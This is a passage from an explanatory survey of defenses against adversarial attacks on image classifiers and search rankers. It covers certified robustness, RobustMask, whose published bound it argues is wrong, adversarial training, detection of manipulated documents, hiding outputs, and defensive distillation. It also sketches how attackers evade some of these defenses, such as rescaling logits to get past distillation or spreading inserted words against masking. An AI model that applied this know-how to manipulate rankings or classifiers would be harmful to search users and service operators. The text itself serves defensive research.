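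A radius of 0.5 is small, equivalent to shifting every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Paniagua and colleagues report that RisingAttacK's successful perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 had average ℓ2 norms of 1.15 for five labels, 2.08 for ten and 3.75 for twenty. A typical successful perturbation is therefore well outside the certified radius.

These attacks might still fail against a smoothed classifier. The base network in the certification experiments was trained differently, and the vote might be unaffected by changes that fool a single run. A fair comparison would require an ordered attack on the smoothed classifier itself, and no such test appears to have been published.

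### Certificates for a few pixels or a patch

Some attackers change a small part of an image a lot instead of changing all of it slightly. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) certify predictions against attackers who change up to a certain number of pixels (the ℓ0 norm). In each copy of an ImageNet picture, they keep a random 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels and replace the rest with a fixed value, instead of adding noise.

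If the attacker alters five pixels, only 9.6% of the copies contain any of them, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than 9.6 percentage points. A label with more than 34.6% of the votes is therefore certain to stay in the top three, however the other votes are divided. It would need more than 59.6% to be certain of staying in first place.

With five altered pixels, the certified top-3 accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 69.2%, and the top-1 accuracy was 60.8%. Converting the earlier ℓ2 certificate to the same setting gave a top-3 accuracy of only 9.0%, because turning a single black pixel white already produces an ℓ2 norm of 1.73. The new guarantee is almost as strong as the method allows, since without further assumptions it could cover at most one more pixel.

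The base network receives only 2% of each picture's pixels, which makes classification harder. Giving it more pixels raises accuracy on unaltered images, but certified accuracy then falls faster as the attacker changes more pixels. Either way, the guarantee doesn't cover the ordered attacks discussed earlier, which change far more than five pixels.

A printed sticker is a more realistic threat than changes to scattered pixels. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CostCert, which protects against arbitrary changes inside one square patch. CostCert cuts the image into overlapping strips, classifies each one and counts the votes, so a patch can affect only the votes from the strips it touches.

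Their example has 17 strips: nine vote for panda, four for dog and four for cat. A patch touches three of the panda strips, leaving panda with six certain votes. Under older certificates, dog and cat could each gain three votes, so both might pass panda with seven. But the attacker controls only three votes in total, and bringing both rivals level with panda takes four, so panda is certain to stay in the top two.

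CostCert certified that the true label would stay in the top five for 64.0% of ImageNet images when a patch covers 3% of the image, compared with 58.3% for the older PatchGuard on the same base network. Without a patch, CostCert's top-5 accuracy was 87.7%. Its guarantee has no sampling error because it checks every possible patch position. Like the other defenses, it guarantees that the true label stays on the list but does not guarantee the order of the labels.

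### RobustMask and search rankings

In search, the danger is usually that an attacker will raise a document's rank. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to prove that no document ranked below K can enter the top K if an attacker changes at most a given number of its words. Such a proof would not stop an attacker from moving a document already in the top K to first place.

RobustMask hides a random share of a document's words, scores many masked copies and averages the results. An attack that changes words can affect only the copies in which at least one changed word is visible. If $\Delta$ is the share of such copies and scores run from 0 to 1, the average can rise by at most $\Delta$. An attack on the document in eleventh place therefore cannot lift it above the one in tenth if the tenth's average is higher by more than $\Delta$.

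The paper's theorem uses a much smaller limit, $\alpha\beta\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of any one mask. This is a mistake, because $\Delta$ is already the sum of the probabilities of all the relevant masks. For example, suppose a document has two words, each copy shows one of them, and the ranker gives a score of 1 if that word is "shoes" and 0 otherwise. If neither word is "shoes", changing one of them to "shoes" raises the average score from 0 to 0.5, but the theorem's limit on the rise is 0.25.

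The error is far larger for real passages. The average passage in the experiments has 58 words, so hiding 90% of them leaves six visible and makes $\alpha$ about one in 40 million. Almost any lead in score would then pass the test.

The published procedure also estimates the factor $\beta$, the average score of the attacked document, from the original document, which is a problem because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will write. The safe value of $\beta$ is 1. With both corrections, protecting this passage against changes to 17 words, or about 30%, would require a lead of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

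Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certified more than 20% of top-10 candidates against changes to 30% of their content. They also report certified top-10 results for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an older method that assumes the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. These figures are not valid guarantees unless the program used a different bound from the one printed in the paper.

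RobustMask can still be useful without a proof. On MS MARCO, hiding 60% of the words lowered the ranker's MRR@10 only from 34.3 to 34.1, while CertDR lowered it to 31.9. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the tests of averaging used 50 to 200 masked copies of each document.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. For images, defenders usually make these inputs with PGD, which searches within a fixed limit for the version of an image with the highest loss, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. The loss normally measures only how well the network predicts the correct label, so the training doesn't directly teach the network to protect the rest of the ranking.

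Adversarial training against top-1 attacks also seems to help against top-k attacks. Tursynbek and colleagues ran kFool on networks trained against top-1 attacks of various strengths and concluded that the training made top-k perturbations harder to find. But kFool is a fast approximation, and on ordinary networks its perturbations were about twice as large as those from the Carlini-Wagner extension. A stronger attack might find smaller perturbations on the adversarially trained networks too.

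Adversarial training can also stop more attacks in practice than randomized smoothing, a defense that comes with a proof of robustness. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) compares defenses for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. On CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing was consistently worse than adversarial training against PGD, though it was often competitive against a Carlini-Wagner-type ℓ2 attack. The comparison covers only the top label.

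For search rankings, Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of adversarial training alongside RobustMask. One uses PGD to alter the numerical representation of the text, and the other trains on documents altered by PAT, the disguised attack from *Order-Disorder*. "Collision" inserts text that the ranker wrongly treats as relevant. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the top ten of a BERT ranker. (The paper's caption calls these figures defense success rates, but its discussion treats them as attack success rates, which is the only reading that makes sense.)

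| Defense | Query added | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Adversarial training with PAT | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% hidden | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

Training with PGD halved PRADA's success rate but made Collision more successful. Training on PAT's documents hardly helped against PAT but did help against attacks that add the query. RobustMask with 60% of words hidden did better than both kinds of training against every attack except PRADA, against which it did about as well as training on PAT's documents.

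For the top twenty, hiding 60% of the words gave no protection against PAT, which succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 24.4% without a defense. The attacks changed no more than 5% of each document. The percentages look like fractions of 41 or 42, so each figure probably comes from about 42 attempts, and a ten-point difference is roughly four attacks.

The four attacks weren't designed to defeat masking. An attacker who knew about the masking might spread the inserted words through the document, so that more of the masked copies would include at least one of them. RobustMask therefore needs to be tested against such an attack, especially since its proof doesn't hold.

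Masking 90% of the words in each document completely stopped all four attacks when the ranker was BGE, a widely used search model. But a ranker given only a tenth of each document may also miss differences that matter to users, and the paper's main accuracy comparison covers only 30% and 60% masking.

### Detecting manipulated documents

A search engine can also try to remove altered documents before ranking them. Liu and colleagues describe earlier tests of detectors that measured how much a text resembled spam, how grammatical it was, or how predictable its words were to a language model. Other detectors were BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on known attacks. They say that ordinary rankers are vulnerable to repeated query words without such a detector.

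A language model can detect nonsense strings, but attackers can try to evade it by writing more fluent text. PAT searches for fluent words, and IDEM uses a language model to write whole sentences. A detector trained on one attack can also miss another, so a useful test would include fluent attacks the detector hasn't seen. Many legitimate pages are badly written, so a detector that relies on fluency may remove them too.

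### Returning less information

A service can give attackers less information by returning fewer labels, rounding the scores or leaving them out. This helps only against attackers who rely on the output, not those who have the model's weights or can build a good enough surrogate from public data.

Removing scores from a model's output does not prevent attacks, but it increases the number of queries they need. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded 90% of the time, using about 234 times as many queries as were needed with all the scores.

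Rounding hides small changes in a score, but it is probably a weaker defense because an attacker can submit several noisy copies of an image and average the outputs, as Ilyas and colleagues did with ranks. In the *Knockoff Nets* experiments, neither rounding nor cutting the output to five probabilities did much to prevent copying of the model.

Shortening the list also makes it less useful to users. The Carlini-Wagner results showed that an attack can change the top label and still leave the true one in the top five, where a user might find it. Smoothing could also guarantee the right answer for more images with five labels than with one. A service might do better to keep the five labels and drop the scores. A search engine is even less able to shorten its list, because the ranked list is its product.

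Hiding outputs can also make a model harder to copy, but a defense against copying doesn't always stop attacks. A watermark, such as the one proposed in *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems*, is meant to help an owner recognize a stolen model, but an attacker can plan an attack using a private copy that the owner never sees.

### Distillation as a defense

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, then uses its soft outputs to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. In use, the second network runs at a temperature of 1. This method is meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so the second network doesn't need to be smaller than the first.

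A network trained at a temperature of 20 learns logits about 20 times as large. For the lizard photograph, it might give logits of 100, 60 and 20 instead of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of agama is then so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to one minus that probability, so it becomes zero and gives an attack based on it no direction in which to change the image.

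Defensive distillation makes the decision boundary harder to find but doesn't move it further away. Carlini and Wagner broke the defense with an attack that later became the baseline for attacks on ordered lists. Their loss compares logits directly, so it still has a useful gradient when the probabilities are rounded to 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues list defensive distillation among the empirical defenses, and adaptive attacks soon defeated many of these.

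The defense would probably disrupt adversarial distillation at first, because Zhang and Wu's loss also uses probabilities. When the true label has a probability of exactly 1, the gradient of their loss is zero for every class. But an attacker with full access could divide the logits by 20 before applying softmax, which would restore the gradient without changing the ranking.

### Defenses aimed at ordered attacks

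No defense designed specifically for ordered attacks appears to have been published as of December 2026. In NC State's 2025 press release, Wu described successful defenses as a goal for future work.

As a starting point for defenses, the RisingAttacK paper by Paniagua and colleagues proposes finding the image patterns that most strongly affect the ranking, then making the network less sensitive to them or focusing adversarial training on them. The paper tests neither idea.

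Adversarial training would be difficult partly because these patterns depend on the target list as well as the image. A defender can't train on all of the nearly 10^15 possible lists of five labels, so protection against some lists would have to carry over to the rest. Training would also be slow. On ResNet-50, RisingAttacK took 1.8 seconds per image for a five-label list with 60 steps. At that speed, attacking each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images once would take about 27 days, and adversarial training normally makes many passes through the data. A practical version would need a much faster attack, which might also be weaker.
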